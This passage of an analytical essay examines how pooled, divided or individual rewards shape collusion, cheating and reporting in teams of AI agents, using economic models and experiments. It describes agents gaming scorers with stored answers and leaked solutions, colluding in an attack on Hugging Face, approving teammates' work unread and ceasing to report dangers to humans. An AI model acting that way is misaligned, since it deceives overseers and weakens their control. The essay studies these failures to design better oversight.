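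Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French state organisations, an accounting agency in Paris and the tobacco monopoly, as evidence that such alliances form. Foremen there mostly sided with their workers, and managers found it very hard to learn what was happening on the shop floor. Tirole also argues that long relationships make these deals easier to enforce, which may be one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post. An overseer of AI agents could start each inspection with a fresh copy that has no history with the team.

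### When a member gains by reporting

Tirole's supervisor has no stake in the agent's work, but a member of a team with a pooled reward does. Let *L* be the amount by which a report lowers the team's reward. If nobody reports the fault, the overseer discovers it later with probability *q*, and the team then loses *D* (the size of that loss, not the agent of the same name). A member who receives a share *s* of the team's reward, and an extra reward *r* for reporting, can expect the following changes:

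- reporting: *r* − *sL*
- keeping quiet: −*sqD*

The member gains by reporting when

*r* > *s*(*L* − *qD*)

Suppose a report lowers the team's reward by 10, and the overseer has an even chance of finding the fault later and deducting 12. Then *L* is 10 and *qD* is 6. If five agents divide the reward equally, *s* is one fifth and B needs a reward of more than 0.8 to report. If each agent receives a copy of the full reward, *s* is 1 and B needs more than 4.

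The fivefold difference matters if the overseer pays for reports in something scarce, such as money. It matters much less in training, where a designer who can choose the numbers freely can add a bonus of 4 as easily as one of 0.8. The threshold is also 8% of a member's reward in both cases, because a member of a successful team receives 10 when the reward is divided and 50 when it is copied.

If the overseer deducts 24 instead of 12 for a fault it discovers later, *qD* rises to 12 and the right-hand side becomes negative. Members then report without any extra reward under either scheme. This works only if the team loses more for a fault discovered later than for one it reports. If it loses 10 either way, keeping quiet is never worse than reporting, because the overseer might not find the fault.

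Individual rewards look better by this measure. B bears none of D's loss, so any reward is enough to make B report, provided D can't pay B to keep quiet. If D can, it would pay up to 4, because it expects to lose 4 more from a report than from silence. Under pooled rewards, other members also have a reason to contribute to the bribe. The table shows the amount the overseer's reward must exceed to get a report from B, with *L* = 10 and *qD* = 6.

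| Reward | No side payments | Side payments cost nothing to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0 | 4 |
| Divided | 0.8 | 4 |
| Copied | 4 | 20 |

With side payments, B has to consider how much the whole group would lose from a report. Dividing the reward spreads that loss without changing its total, so the threshold is the same as for individual rewards, whereas copying the reward multiplies the loss by five.

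But the figure of 20 is probably too high. A, C, D and E would each have to contribute 4 to the bribe, and each would rather leave this to the others, so free riding makes it harder to bribe B to stay silent. They may also have nothing to offer B. If every agent receives exactly the team's reward, with no private losses, any favour that raises B's reward raises everyone else's by the same amount. An agent can offer a real side payment only if agents also value something that isn't shared, such as their own computing time.

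### Silence without a bribe

The strongest worry about pooled rewards is that agents will hide problems from their overseer without being bribed. The team's reward depends on how good the overseer believes its work is, so an agent that reports a problem lowers every member's reward, including its own, and gets nothing to offset the loss. Each agent therefore keeps quiet out of self-interest. Because this requires no agreement between them, the overseer can search their messages for a corrupt deal and find none.

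This argument is valid, but a designer can change each of its premises.

The reward doesn't always depend on what the overseer believes. If the clinic paid according to how many patients turned up for their appointments over the following year, lost bookings would reduce the team's reward whether or not B reported them. Reporting them might even increase the reward, because the fault would be repaired sooner. But designers usually can't wait a year to score agents in training, so they rely on tests and graders, and most rewards of this kind do depend on what the overseer believes.

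Reporting a fault also lowers the overseer's estimate of a program's value by less if the overseer already expects hidden faults. Suppose three in ten programs contain an unreported fault worth 10 points. An overseer that knows this will value a silent team's program at 47 instead of 50. Reporting a fault then lowers that value by 7 points instead of 10, and if *qD* is still 6, the threshold under a copied reward falls from 4 to 1. An automatic test suite doesn't adjust for hidden faults, because it gives full marks to any program that passes.

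The designer can choose whether every member bears the loss. The overseer could leave the reporter's reward at 50 while reducing the others' to 40, which makes *s* zero for the reporter alone. The agents would still share the reward in every session without a report. In Tirole's terms, however, B would be back in the position of the engineer on a fixed wage, and D could try to bribe it to stay silent.

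An agent that reports a problem to the overseer may lose its share of a joint reward. The chance of later discovery, rewards for informants, and the agent's dispositions could offset that loss. The Claude agents in Vaid's experiments reported the faulty test without being rewarded for it, but they had no shared reward to lose.

Even when all the premises hold, they only establish an incentive, and a trained agent may not respond to an incentive it never encountered in training. Reinforcement learning can teach silence only if agents notice faults during training, can report them, sometimes do, and score lower as a result. If the agents never had a way to reach the overseer during training, no update discouraged them from using one.

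Where such choices do come up, agents could learn from them quickly. Suppose a report lowers the team's score by 10, no unreported fault comes to light during training, and scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of about 7, as in the earlier example of eight teams. The benefit of silence then reaches twice its standard error after about four sessions with a report and four without. Noise from teammates makes careful testing hard to learn, but it would do little to stop agents learning to stay silent, because the penalty for reporting is so large. If reports earn more than silence, the same calculation shows how quickly agents could learn to report.

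Agents that reason about their scores, like the late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied, could keep quiet at the first chance, without this practice. Other agents would rely on habits from the rest of their training, which might include reporting bugs frankly, as learned from human programmers. The incentive to stay silent is therefore a good reason to test a team, but it doesn't reliably predict how often its members will hide things.

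### Individual and relative pay

Agents can collude even without a shared reward, as long as they can return each other's favours. If the overseer scores each agent's own module and relies on teammates to review it, B and D can approve each other's bad code. Both agents' scores rise, and the clinic is left with the bad code.

Relative pay gives workers a different reason to act together. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied pickers on a British fruit farm that switched from relative pay to piece rates. Under relative pay, a picker who worked faster raised the standard for the other pickers and so lowered the others' pay. Under piece rates, which don't have this effect, the average worker was at least 50% more productive.

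The clinic's agents would be tempted to slack together if each earned 10 times its own output divided by the team's average output. If all five produce 10, each earns 10. If all five produce 5, each still earns 10, for half the effort. But an agent that produces 10 while the others produce 5 raises the average to 6 and earns about 16.7. Slacking together therefore requires each agent to pass up that higher reward, and purely selfish agents that couldn't influence each other wouldn't do so.

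The pickers managed it partly because of their relationships, holding back more when they worked alongside friends. They did so only where they could see one another, which rules out simple kindness, since a kind worker would also go easy on colleagues who weren't watching. More likely, they held back because pickers could notice and punish anyone who worked too fast. The pickers slowed each other down with the same power that Che and Yoo's agents use to keep each other working.

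The trouble came from linking pay so that one worker's effort hurt the others. Piece rates also reward individuals, and they removed the problem, so it would be a stretch to conclude that individual pay in general causes collusion. It would also be a stretch to conclude that the pickers had an explicit agreement.

Relative reward has the opposite effect on reporting. Suppose each of five agents receives its own score minus the team's average. If B reports D's fault and D's score falls by 10, the average falls by 2, so D loses 8 and each teammate gains 2. B therefore has a reason to report D without any extra reward, but also a reason to accuse D falsely. If only B knows about the fault, D can still bribe B to stay silent by transferring any amount of reward between 2 and 8.

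### When agents know more than the overseer

*Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) shows that stopping teammates from seeing each other's work, in order to prevent secret deals about what they know, can leave the principal much worse off. In the paper's model, one agent writes a plan and another carries it out. The second agent can tell from the plan whether the first worked hard, but the principal sees only whether the project succeeds.

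Suppose A writes the booking system's specification and B builds the program. Work costs each agent 4. The project succeeds 80% of the time if both work, 30% if only one does and 20% if neither does. Neither agent has any money, so wages can't fall below zero.

The principal could ask B to report on A. If the project succeeds, B receives 8 whatever it reports, and A receives 5 if B reports that A worked. When both agents work, they expect to receive 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 between them and keep 2.4 after their costs. When both idle and B falsely reports that A worked, they expect 0.2 × 13 = 2.6 and have no costs. Both can do better by idling if A passes most of its 5 to B when the project succeeds.

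The principal can prevent this by raising the total payment for success to 13.33. The pair is then left with about 2.67 whether it works or idles, and the principal no longer needs the reports. The principal can even pay everything to B and let B pay A, much as a building contractor pays an architect.

| What the agents can see and do | Least the principal must expect to pay |
|---|---|
| B sees A's work, and they can't make side deals | 10.40 |
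| B sees A's work, and they can make side deals | 10.67 |
| Neither sees the other's work | 12.80 |

These figures are specific to this example, but Baliga and Sjöström prove in general that letting B see A's work costs the principal less than isolating the agents, even if they collude. In their model, the principal's best response to collusion is to stop asking for reports and pay for joint success. If A's work is costly and makes B's much more productive, the principal may do better to put A in charge of the money, or to pay both agents directly.

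This is a strong argument for pooled rewards, but it depends on everyone seeing whether the project has succeeded. The agents can make deals about effort and what they report, but they can't make a failed project look like a success. The clinic's agents can do this if no test covers D's fault. Paying for the result makes teammates' private knowledge useful to a principal who can measure the result accurately, but if the agents can influence the measurement, it gives them a reason to use that knowledge to hide faults.

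Baliga and Sjöström also describe how secrecy can break up a deal. If the principal pays random wages in private, and sometimes pays nothing, an agent that has promised a bribe can always claim to have received no wage. If reports are secret, A can't check whether B kept its promise to stay quiet. But when wages are money, secret reports let the principal save A's wage by persuading B to accuse A falsely. An overseer that gives numerical rewards doesn't have this incentive, because it gains nothing by giving less.

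An overseer of AI agents could easily set up a private channel for reports, but it would have to keep those reports hidden from the other agents. In a system like Avalon-M1, whose agents can read any teammate's full record, D could look up what B had written. A copied reward can also reveal that a report was made. If the team's score drops by 10 soon after B finds the fault, the other four can infer that someone reported it, though in a team of five they may not know who.

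## Cheating and reporting with and without a shared reward

Suppose the clinic's overseer has no tests of its own and relies on each agent to report how many tests its module passes. If E falsely reports one extra pass, it gains 1 under an individual or copied reward, but only 0.2 under an equal division. A selfish agent with even a slight dislike of lying should therefore lie least when the team divides its reward, but in at least one experiment, people lied most under that arrangement.

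### Lying with a partner

In *Lying and team incentives* (2013), Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues asked subjects in Bonn and Cologne to roll a die in private and write down the result. Each point was worth €1, except that a six earned nothing, so honest subjects would have reported 2.5 points on average. Subjects paid only for their own report averaged 3.31. Subjects in pairs that split the total of their two reports equally averaged 3.86, although a false point earned the liar only 50 cents. Lying could add at most 2.5 points to the honest average, and the individually paid subjects claimed 32% of that, compared with 54% for the pairs.

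People in pairs might lie more because lying also helps their partner, or because nobody can be sure which of the two lied. To separate these explanations, Conrads and colleagues set up a second kind of pair. One member received half of their own report plus half of a computer's die roll. The other received half of their own report plus half of their partner's report.

| Liar's gain per false point | Lie also raises partner's pay | Partner's report affects liar's pay | Average report |
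|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | No | No | 3.31 |
| €0.50 | Yes | Yes | 3.86 |
| €0.50 | Yes | No | 3.36 |
| €0.50 | No | Yes | 3.63 |

Conrads and colleagues conclude that team pay encouraged lying mainly by spreading responsibility. When a subject's pay no longer depended on the partner's report, the average report fell from 3.86 to 3.36, close to the figure for individual pay. When the lie no longer helped the partner, the average fell only to 3.63, a drop that could be due to chance. But the data are compatible with a drop as large as 0.6 points, so kindness to a partner may matter too.

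Pooling the rewards didn't make lies harder to detect, because the experimenters collected a separate sheet from each subject and couldn't see the die under either scheme. The pairs apparently felt less responsible for their lies.

Each member of a group gains less from a lie when the reward is divided than when everyone receives the full amount. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied pairs in which both members received the full amount. Player A privately rolled a die and reported the result. Player B saw the report, then rolled another die and reported that result. If the reports matched, each player earned that number of euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Weisel and Shalvi also tried other ways of paying B and had some people play both roles alone.

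| Arrangement | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 |
| Both earn the number they report | 16.3 |
| B earns €6 for any match | 15.3 |
| B earns €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| One person plays both roles | 11.0 |
| B earns €1 whether or not the reports match | 8.3 |

Many people cheated without a partner, but pairs with a shared reward reported about 50% more matches. When B's pay was fixed, the number of reported matches roughly halved. B still reported more than twice as many as honest play would produce, although only A profited from them. So an overseer can't assume that a reviewer with a fixed reward has no reason to approve false work.

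The partners also seem to have influenced each other. In five of the 20 pairs with a shared reward, A reported a six in every round, and all five B players in those pairs reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 B players always reported a match.

Later studies mostly point in the same direction, with some exceptions. A replication by Wouda and colleagues found a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. When pairs played face to face in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty*, B players lied more than people playing alone, but A players didn't. In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Abuova, Tietz and Grueneisen, 2025), children aged six to eight in Kazakhstan were more likely to cheat when a partner would also benefit. But the seven preregistered studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found no credible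 evidence that people lie more when they feel committed to someone else. That result counts against commitment as an explanation of why partners lie together, though shared pay could still encourage lying for other reasons.

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined 123 experimental conditions with 10,923 participants. They measured a group's dishonesty as

(the group's report − the report expected from honesty) ÷ (the highest possible report − the report expected from honesty)

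so 0 means honesty and 1 means the largest possible lie. The average was 0.36. In the 32 conditions that used Weisel and Shalvi's game with equal pay for both players, pairs matched in 52% of rounds, compared with 82% in the original experiment. That is slightly below the 55% that Weisel and Shalvi found for people playing alone. Because the studies used different participants, this doesn't show that sharing the reward has no effect, but the original experiment probably overstates how much people usually cheat in pairs.

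The meta-analysis by Leib and colleagues included only groups, so it can't show whether groups lie more than individuals. Dishonesty was about 10 percentage points lower in groups whose members could earn different amounts than in groups whose members earned equal amounts. The margin of error was about 12 points, so the difference wasn't significant, but a fairly large effect remains possible. Groups of two and groups of three didn't differ significantly either. Groups lied less when the money came from a charity or from other participants instead of the experimenters.

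Much of this may not carry over to trained agents, because an agent that learns only from its score has no feeling of responsibility to share with others. But when the reward is copied to each teammate, an agent that reviews a teammate's false work gains by confirming it, just as player B does.

### A model trained on a collective reward

Avalon-M1 provides the most detailed evidence so far about how a collective reward changes language-model agents. Zarov and colleagues first trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA to imitate 38,374 examples from another model. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning in 147 environments, which included software projects, trading, scientific problems and games.

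At the start of a task, the chief plans the work and decides which specialists to hire. The agents then work at the same time, sharing files and a message board. Every token they write receives the same advantage, based on the team's total reward.

An agent that makes a faulty tool call receives a small penalty on its own tokens, so the reward is not entirely shared. Teams also lose reward if they hire fewer specialists than their budget allows. A deadline, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, makes it worthwhile to divide the work. One fifth of the attempts used a single agent with no specialists.

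Training raised the model's average score across 16 benchmarks, taken over several team sizes, from 46.3% to 51.8%. The trained model also did better with up to eight specialists than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by an average of 3.6 percentage points across all 16. The score rose from 23.8% to 39.0% on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, but fell from 48.3% to 41.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line.

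Much of a team's advantage came from writing more text. When Zarov and colleagues made a lone agent write as much as the whole team, it recovered about four fifths of the team's gain but took about three times as long. These comparisons measure what a team adds after the model has been trained, so they don't show whether a collective reward trains a better team than individual rewards would.

Members also checked each other's work more often. In 67% of teams, up from 40%, at least one agent reviewed a teammate's work and gave a verdict. Reviewing jobs, such as verifier or critic, grew from 13% to 26% of hires. In nearly 60% of teams, up from 10%, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate.

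Some of the reviews were useful. In one task, a verifier recalculated all 30 test cases for an optical design and found that the design failed every optical requirement, although a teammate had reported a good result. The teammate then recalculated and found a bug in its own script. In a betting task, an analyst showed that a colleague's model would lose money, and the chief stopped the trading. Other reviews were wrong, including one in which a specialist miscounted the atoms in a ring and wrongly corrected a colleague who had counted them properly.

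This is the mutual monitoring one would expect from a copied reward when a fault lowers the team's score. But the hiring rules may also have contributed, because a chief that has to fill eight positions may run out of other useful jobs to assign. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how much reviewing contributed to the higher scores.

The teams also learned to exploit faulty scoring. In a task that called for a C compiler, one agent submitted a table of stored answers and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. In 24 of 66 attempts in another environment, agents downloaded material that contained the solution. Those attempts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Zarov and colleagues made 305 repairs to the environments and supporting code during training.

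Agents trained alone also learn such tricks, so the tricks aren't evidence against pooling rewards. But uniform credit could make teammates more tolerant of cheating. If E's cheating raises the clinic team's score, the update also reinforces any message in which a teammate approved of the cheating. With individual rewards, those messages would get no reward, although all five copies would still learn to cheat because they share weights.

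### Games in which each agent has something to lose

Zarov and colleagues tested whether the agents' cooperation carried over to games with individual stakes. They used versions of the model saved between steps 50 and 200 of training.

In a public goods game, agents gave about half of their money to the group at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150. By the end of training, at step 200, they again gave about half. Agents from late in training usually started generously and then gave less. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the last round in 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100.

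When the agents could punish one another, they gave 94–97% at every stage of training. This suggests that the threat of punishment worked on the model from the start and kept working. Giving didn't trend upward during training, so the result doesn't suggest that the collective reward taught the agents to enforce cooperation.

Cooperation declined more steadily in the stag hunt. Each of eight agents chose either a "hare", which guaranteed 4 tokens, or a "stag", which paid more but only if at least six agents chose it. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Agents increasingly wrote about the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but their language didn't become more openly selfish. They seem to have become less willing to rely on each other, even though they were all copies of one model and would all have gained by choosing the stag.

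In a third game, eight agents had a limited supply of air, and two had to leave for the others to survive. Up to step 190, enough agents left in time in all 270 runs. At step 200, two of 30 runs failed. In both failed runs, the crew drew lots, but most of the selected agents stayed and nobody else volunteered. One selected agent said it was happy to go if the group wanted, then waited for the group to decide.

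Training on a collective reward therefore didn't make the agents consistently put the group first. During training, every agent received a reward for the team's result, so none had to give up anything of its own to help. In the games, helping could require such a sacrifice, and cooperation depended on what the agents expected from each other and whether anyone could punish them.

### Refusing without reporting

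The oversight scenarios tested whether agents would refuse to do something harmful and whether they would tell a human about it. In one, agents could take control from a human committee. In another, engineers faced pressure to sign a safety report that someone had altered to hide a danger. In the third, which Zarov and colleagues modelled on OpenAI's incident of July 2026, other agents urged the agents being tested to join a cyberattack. Each version of the model went through each scenario 30 times.

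| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to a human authority |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | None of 2,400 agents did it | In every run at step 50, but at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
| Altered safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | By 68% of engineers at step 50, 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 and 53% at step 200 |
| Cyberattack | No agent under test took part | In 77% of runs at step 50, 20% at step 100, at most 3% from step 150 and none from step 186 |

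The refusals are reassuring, but they don't show the overseer that anything is wrong. The cyberattack result is probably the most worrying, because other agents were pressing for an attack that a human could have stopped. At least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97–100% of runs until step 180, so the agents mostly thought of reporting and decided against it. By step 200, that share had fallen to 70%.

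In the cyberattack test, the agents that urged an attack ran on the step 150 version of the model for all tests up to step 180. From step 186, they ran on whichever version was being tested, so the pressure may have differed. Reporting had already almost disappeared by then, so this change can't explain most of the decline.

Zarov and colleagues call the pattern "insularity". They suggest it arose because training didn't reward reporting to anyone outside the team, but they say their experiments don't isolate the cause.

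Growing loyalty to the team doesn't by itself explain the timing. Between steps 50 and 100, reports fell sharply in two scenarios while giving in the public goods game rose, which is consistent with growing loyalty. But by step 150 giving had collapsed, while reports in those two scenarios stayed rare. Reporting of the altered safety report recovered late in training, even though the agents were still learning from a collective reward.

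### The comparison that is missing

Zarov and colleagues didn't train a second set of teams with the same model, tasks and tools but individual rewards, so we can't tell what effect the collective reward had. They did compare Avalon-M1 with Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA developed from the same base model but with a different training programme. That comparison covered only benchmark scores, not the games or oversight scenarios.

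Zarov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison. Even that comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of pooling rewards, because a lone agent has neither a shared reward nor teammates. If it kept reporting problems, the difference could be due to the lack of a shared reward or the lack of teammates.

The decline in reporting therefore has several possible explanations:

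- The collective reward may have taught agents to protect the team's score.
- Working in a team may have taught them to take problems to colleagues instead of outsiders, whatever the reward.
- Any reinforcement learning that rewards only the task may weaken habits that never earn anything.
- The deadline may have discouraged agents from spending time on anything that didn't raise the score. In a typical training step, 35–50% of attempts ran until time was up.

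Zarov and colleagues also lengthened the tasks, used larger batches and added new environments during training. They trained the model only once, so some of the fluctuations between versions may be peculiar to that run. The results start at step 50, so they don't show how the model behaved before reinforcement learning.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that the training environments gave agents no way to report outside the team. If so, no agent ever lost reward by reporting, and training couldn't directly teach the model to stay silent. This is a problem for the idea that agents learned to protect the score.

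Pooling the reward could also have caused the silence less directly, even though the agents never lost anything by reporting. A copied reward makes it worthwhile to warn teammates and repair their mistakes, and the agents did more of both. They may have learned to handle problems within the team, and then done so when they should have told a human. Individual rewards would teach this less strongly, because an agent would gain less by helping its teammates.

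Evidence also suggests that agents can become less likely to report wrongdoing even when they share no reward. Zarov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Agrawal and colleagues in which single agents reported wrongdoing less often when tasks were more complex or when they had alternatives to reporting.

### Agents that cheated together on separate tasks

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate during a test of hacking skills. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many agents had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed, so they shared an interest in deceiving the automated scorer. They were also generally inclined to help their "peers". One agent coordinated much of the work,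 and others recruited volunteers who risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The recruiters often chose agents with little of their budget left, so some volunteers gave up less than it appears. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced this behaviour.

### How much pooling explains

Agents can cheat together without a shared reward. Each of the OpenAI agents had its own task, but a method for deceiving the scorer could help many of them. This resembled Jha and colleagues' maze, where agents shared information under individual rewards, because one agent's discovery could help another reach its own goal. Vaid's agents also copied their teammates' cheating without a shared reward.

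The incident is weaker evidence about rewards during training, because the agents' willingness to take risks for each other might have come from a reward they shared then. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The incident therefore shows only that agents can collude without sharing a reward at the time.

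A shared reward isn't sufficient to produce cheating either. Avalon-M1's agents learned almost entirely from a shared reward, yet they refused the harmful acts in the oversight scenarios, and many still reported the altered safety report at the end of training. Half of the B players in Weisel and Shalvi's main experiment didn't claim a match in every round, although both players would have profited. These cases involve different temptations, but in each, some people or agents passed up a dishonest gain.

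Shared weights alone can't explain the collusion either. About 95% of the agents in the OpenAI incident were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and reach the same conclusions. But the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents with different weights also took part. And in the stag hunt, identical copies often failed to coordinate on the choice that was best for all of them.

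Training agents to collaborate and giving them no reward for reporting both seem likely to contribute. An agent that has learned to accept requests from its peers may accept a harmful one, and an agent that has never gained by contacting an overseer may not do so when it should. Avalon-M1 combines both conditions with shared weights and a collective reward, so it can't show how much each one contributes. Nakamura and colleagues' audit doesn't separate them either, because it varied the agents' private channels and instructions but not their training.

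Pooling rewards is therefore one possible cause among several. The case that it encourages people to lie is fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain. For AI agents, the case rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on a single training run without a comparison. The fall in reporting is a strong reason to test teams trained on collective rewards before relying on them to raise an alarm, though individual rewards might not have prevented it.

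A fairly simple experiment could separate the main explanations. Researchers could train teams built from one small model, giving some teams individual rewards and others copied rewards. Within each group, only some teams would be able to report faults to an overseer during training. A report would lower the score of the faulty work, as it does on the clinic's project. The researchers would then test all four kinds of team on the same oversight scenarios.

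If agents stay silent because reports cost them reward, reporting should fall most in teams that have a copied reward and a way to report. If agents lose habits that aren't rewarded, reporting should fall under both copied and individual rewards when there is no way to report. If agents learn from a copied reward to keep problems within the team, reporting should fall further under copied rewards than under individual ones, even when no agent could have made a report during training. Researchers would have to repeat each kind of training several times, because reporting of the altered safety report fell by almost half and then recovered within a single run.

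## Rewards for overseers and for members who report

An experiment like that would vary only the team's rewards, but the overseer may also be an AI system that learns from rewards. A designer then has to decide whether the overseer should share the team's reward. If the clinic's AI overseer received a copy of that reward, it would lose 10 by reporting D's fault, just as any member would. Training would then favour approval even if nobody bribed the overseer.

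*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which one model both writes answers and grades them. Its reward can rise because the answers improve or because the grading becomes more lenient, and ordinary training doesn't distinguish the two. Trained this way, the model lost about 19 points in 400 steps on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Rewarding correct verdicts can also favour careless approval, although it seems safer. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that check each other's code. Agents were allowed to accept their partner's work only after reading the complete log, but the logs were far too long to send through the channel between the agents. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, so accepting usually earned points.

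Cahyono tested pairs of agents from three models that had already begun to accept work without the log. While the reward continued, both agents accepted in 83–100% of episodes, depending on the model. After being told that the rewards had stopped, they still did so in 56–100%. A 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance had no significant effect. Adding a message that named the violation lowered the rate to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% for the other two models. When Cahyono let the complete logs through, the agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. An overseer therefore needs access to the evidence as well as a suitable reward.

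### Paying for verified findings

*PROVE* (2026) trains agents that check each other's work with a reward that depends on whether they had evidence for their verdict:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available, work sound | +1 | −1 |
| Evidence available, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No evidence | −1 | 0 |

If nine programs in ten are sound, an overseer that accepts everything unread is right 90% of the time. Under this scheme, it loses 1 point for each program it accepts unread. *VeriCUA* (2026) uses a milder version for a model that judges whether other agents completed a task on a computer. The judge receives a larger penalty for a wrong verdict if it didn't investigate first, and the lowest reward if it reaches no verdict.

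False alarms need a penalty too. Suppose the clinic's overseer gains 10 for each fault that an independent test confirms and loses 5 for each false alarm. It then gains on average by flagging a module whenever the chance of a real fault is above one third. If it loses 10 for each false alarm, the chance has to be above one half.

The overseer also needs a reason to search. If examining a module reduces its payoff by 1 and always reveals any fault, searching is worthwhile only when more than one module in ten is faulty. A careful team would therefore weaken the overseer's incentive to search. The clinic could restore it by planting known faults in some modules and removing them afterwards.

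The overseer must not be able to fake the confirmation. *RECEIPT* (2026) tested agents that look for a type of security flaw in websites. When a signal in the browser counted as proof, agents often produced the signal by editing the database or files directly. Only 9% of the findings accepted this way were real, compared with 45% when the agents judged their own success. With the full set of protections, which included separating the roles and isolating the test environment, all 14 accepted findings were real.

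### The case for one shared reward

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, propose the opposite arrangement, in which an agent and its human overseer have the same reward. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to go ahead or ask, and the overseer simultaneously chooses whether to trust it or step in. The proposed action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the overseer steps in, in which case the overseer can replace the action or shut the system down.

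Both players receive

*R* = −λ × *unsafe* − *c*<sub>ask</sub> × *ask* − *c*<sub>over</sub> × *oversee*

where *unsafe* is 1 if the action carried out is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms work in the same way. The reward therefore includes both the harm from violations and the cost of preventing them.

Overman and Bayati prove several guarantees:

- If the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the overseer can't lose by it. This is obvious when the rewards are identical. The proof extends it to some games with different rewards, provided that no part of the human's reward outside their common interest rises when the agent asks more often.
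- If some pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable. Neither player can reduce that cost by changing its own policy while keeping the system safe.
- A large enough penalty λ makes the best pair of policies safe. If every unsafe pair has at least a probability η of causing a violation, the theorem requires λ > (*c*<sub>ask</sub> + *c*<sub>over</sub>) ÷ [(1 − γ)η], where γ is the discount factor.

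With costs of 0.1 each and γ = 0.99, the last condition requires a penalty above 20 ÷ η. A penalty of 50 would be enough if every unsafe pair had more than a 40% chance of causing a violation. But the proof counts each violation at full weight, while the reward discounts later ones, so the penalty may have to be larger if violations can happen late.

The scheme worked well in a test with two fine-tuned copies of a language model, one of which played the human. Their tasks included giving guests access to a smart lock based on vague instructions. After training with the shared reward, the agent asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

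These results depend on scoring what actually happened. The test scenarios specified the risks in advance, and neither player could affect whether a violation counted. The incentive to ask could disappear if the penalty applied only to recorded violations. For example, if an action has a 50% chance of causing a violation and the penalty is 50, the expected penalty for acting alone is 25, compared with a combined deduction of 0.2 for asking and stepping in. But if the agent can keep 99.5% of violations out of the record, the expected penalty for acting alone falls to 0.125, and both players score higher by skipping the check.

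The first guarantee still holds in this case, but only for the recorded scores, so it no longer protects the people the violation harms. An AI overseer that has to record violations would lose 50 for each one it entered. A shared reward therefore suits training in which the designer already knows which actions are unsafe, but not an overseer whose job is to identify them.

### How much to pay an informant

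Members of the team can stay in the pool and still earn something extra for reporting. As before, a true report pays if the reward for it, *r*, exceeds *s*(*L* − *qD*), where *s* is a member's share of the team's reward, *L* is the team's loss from a report and *qD* is its expected loss from silence. A fabricated report that the overseer believes costs its author *sL* and prevents no later loss, because there was no fault to find. The reward should therefore satisfy

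*s*(*L* − *qD*) < *r* < *sL*

With *L* = 10 and *qD* = 6, this gives a range of 0.8 to 2 under a five-way division and 4 to 10 under a copied reward. With purely individual rewards, *s* is zero and the range disappears, because B loses nothing when D's score falls. Any reward large enough to induce a true report would then also induce a false one.

Within the range, B does best by helping D repair the fault. Suppose the reward is copied and *r* is 7. A repair leaves B no worse off if there is time for it, a report leaves B 3 worse off, and silence leaves it 6 worse off on average. B therefore reports only faults the team can't repair.

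Individual rewards need a penalty for reports that the overseer rejects. Let *p* be the penalty, *u* the chance that the overseer upholds a true report, and *f* the chance that it upholds a false one. If rejecting a true report doesn't change the chance of finding the fault later, the range becomes

*s*(*L* − *qD*) + *p*(1 − *u*)/*u* < *r* < *sL* + *p*(1 − *f*)/*f*

The last column below assumes that *p* is 4, *u* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1.

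| Team's reward | Range for *r*, no penalty | Range for *r*, penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | None | 1 to 36 |
| Divided | 0.8 to 2 | 1.8 to 38 |
| Copied | 4 to 10 | 5 to 46 |

The penalty works only if the overseer upholds most true reports. If it upheld only one in five, an honest member would need another 16 points to make up for the risk of a penalty. With individual rewards, no value of *r* works unless the overseer is more likely to uphold true reports than false ones.

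*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company that provides an agent sets aside money, and a user who reports a verified breach of the agent's rules receives it. The system detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained any, but only after the researchers made the agents keep structured records of permissions and security-relevant actions. Its detection rate was lower when this information was scattered through ordinary conversation.

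### Cartels and securities fraud

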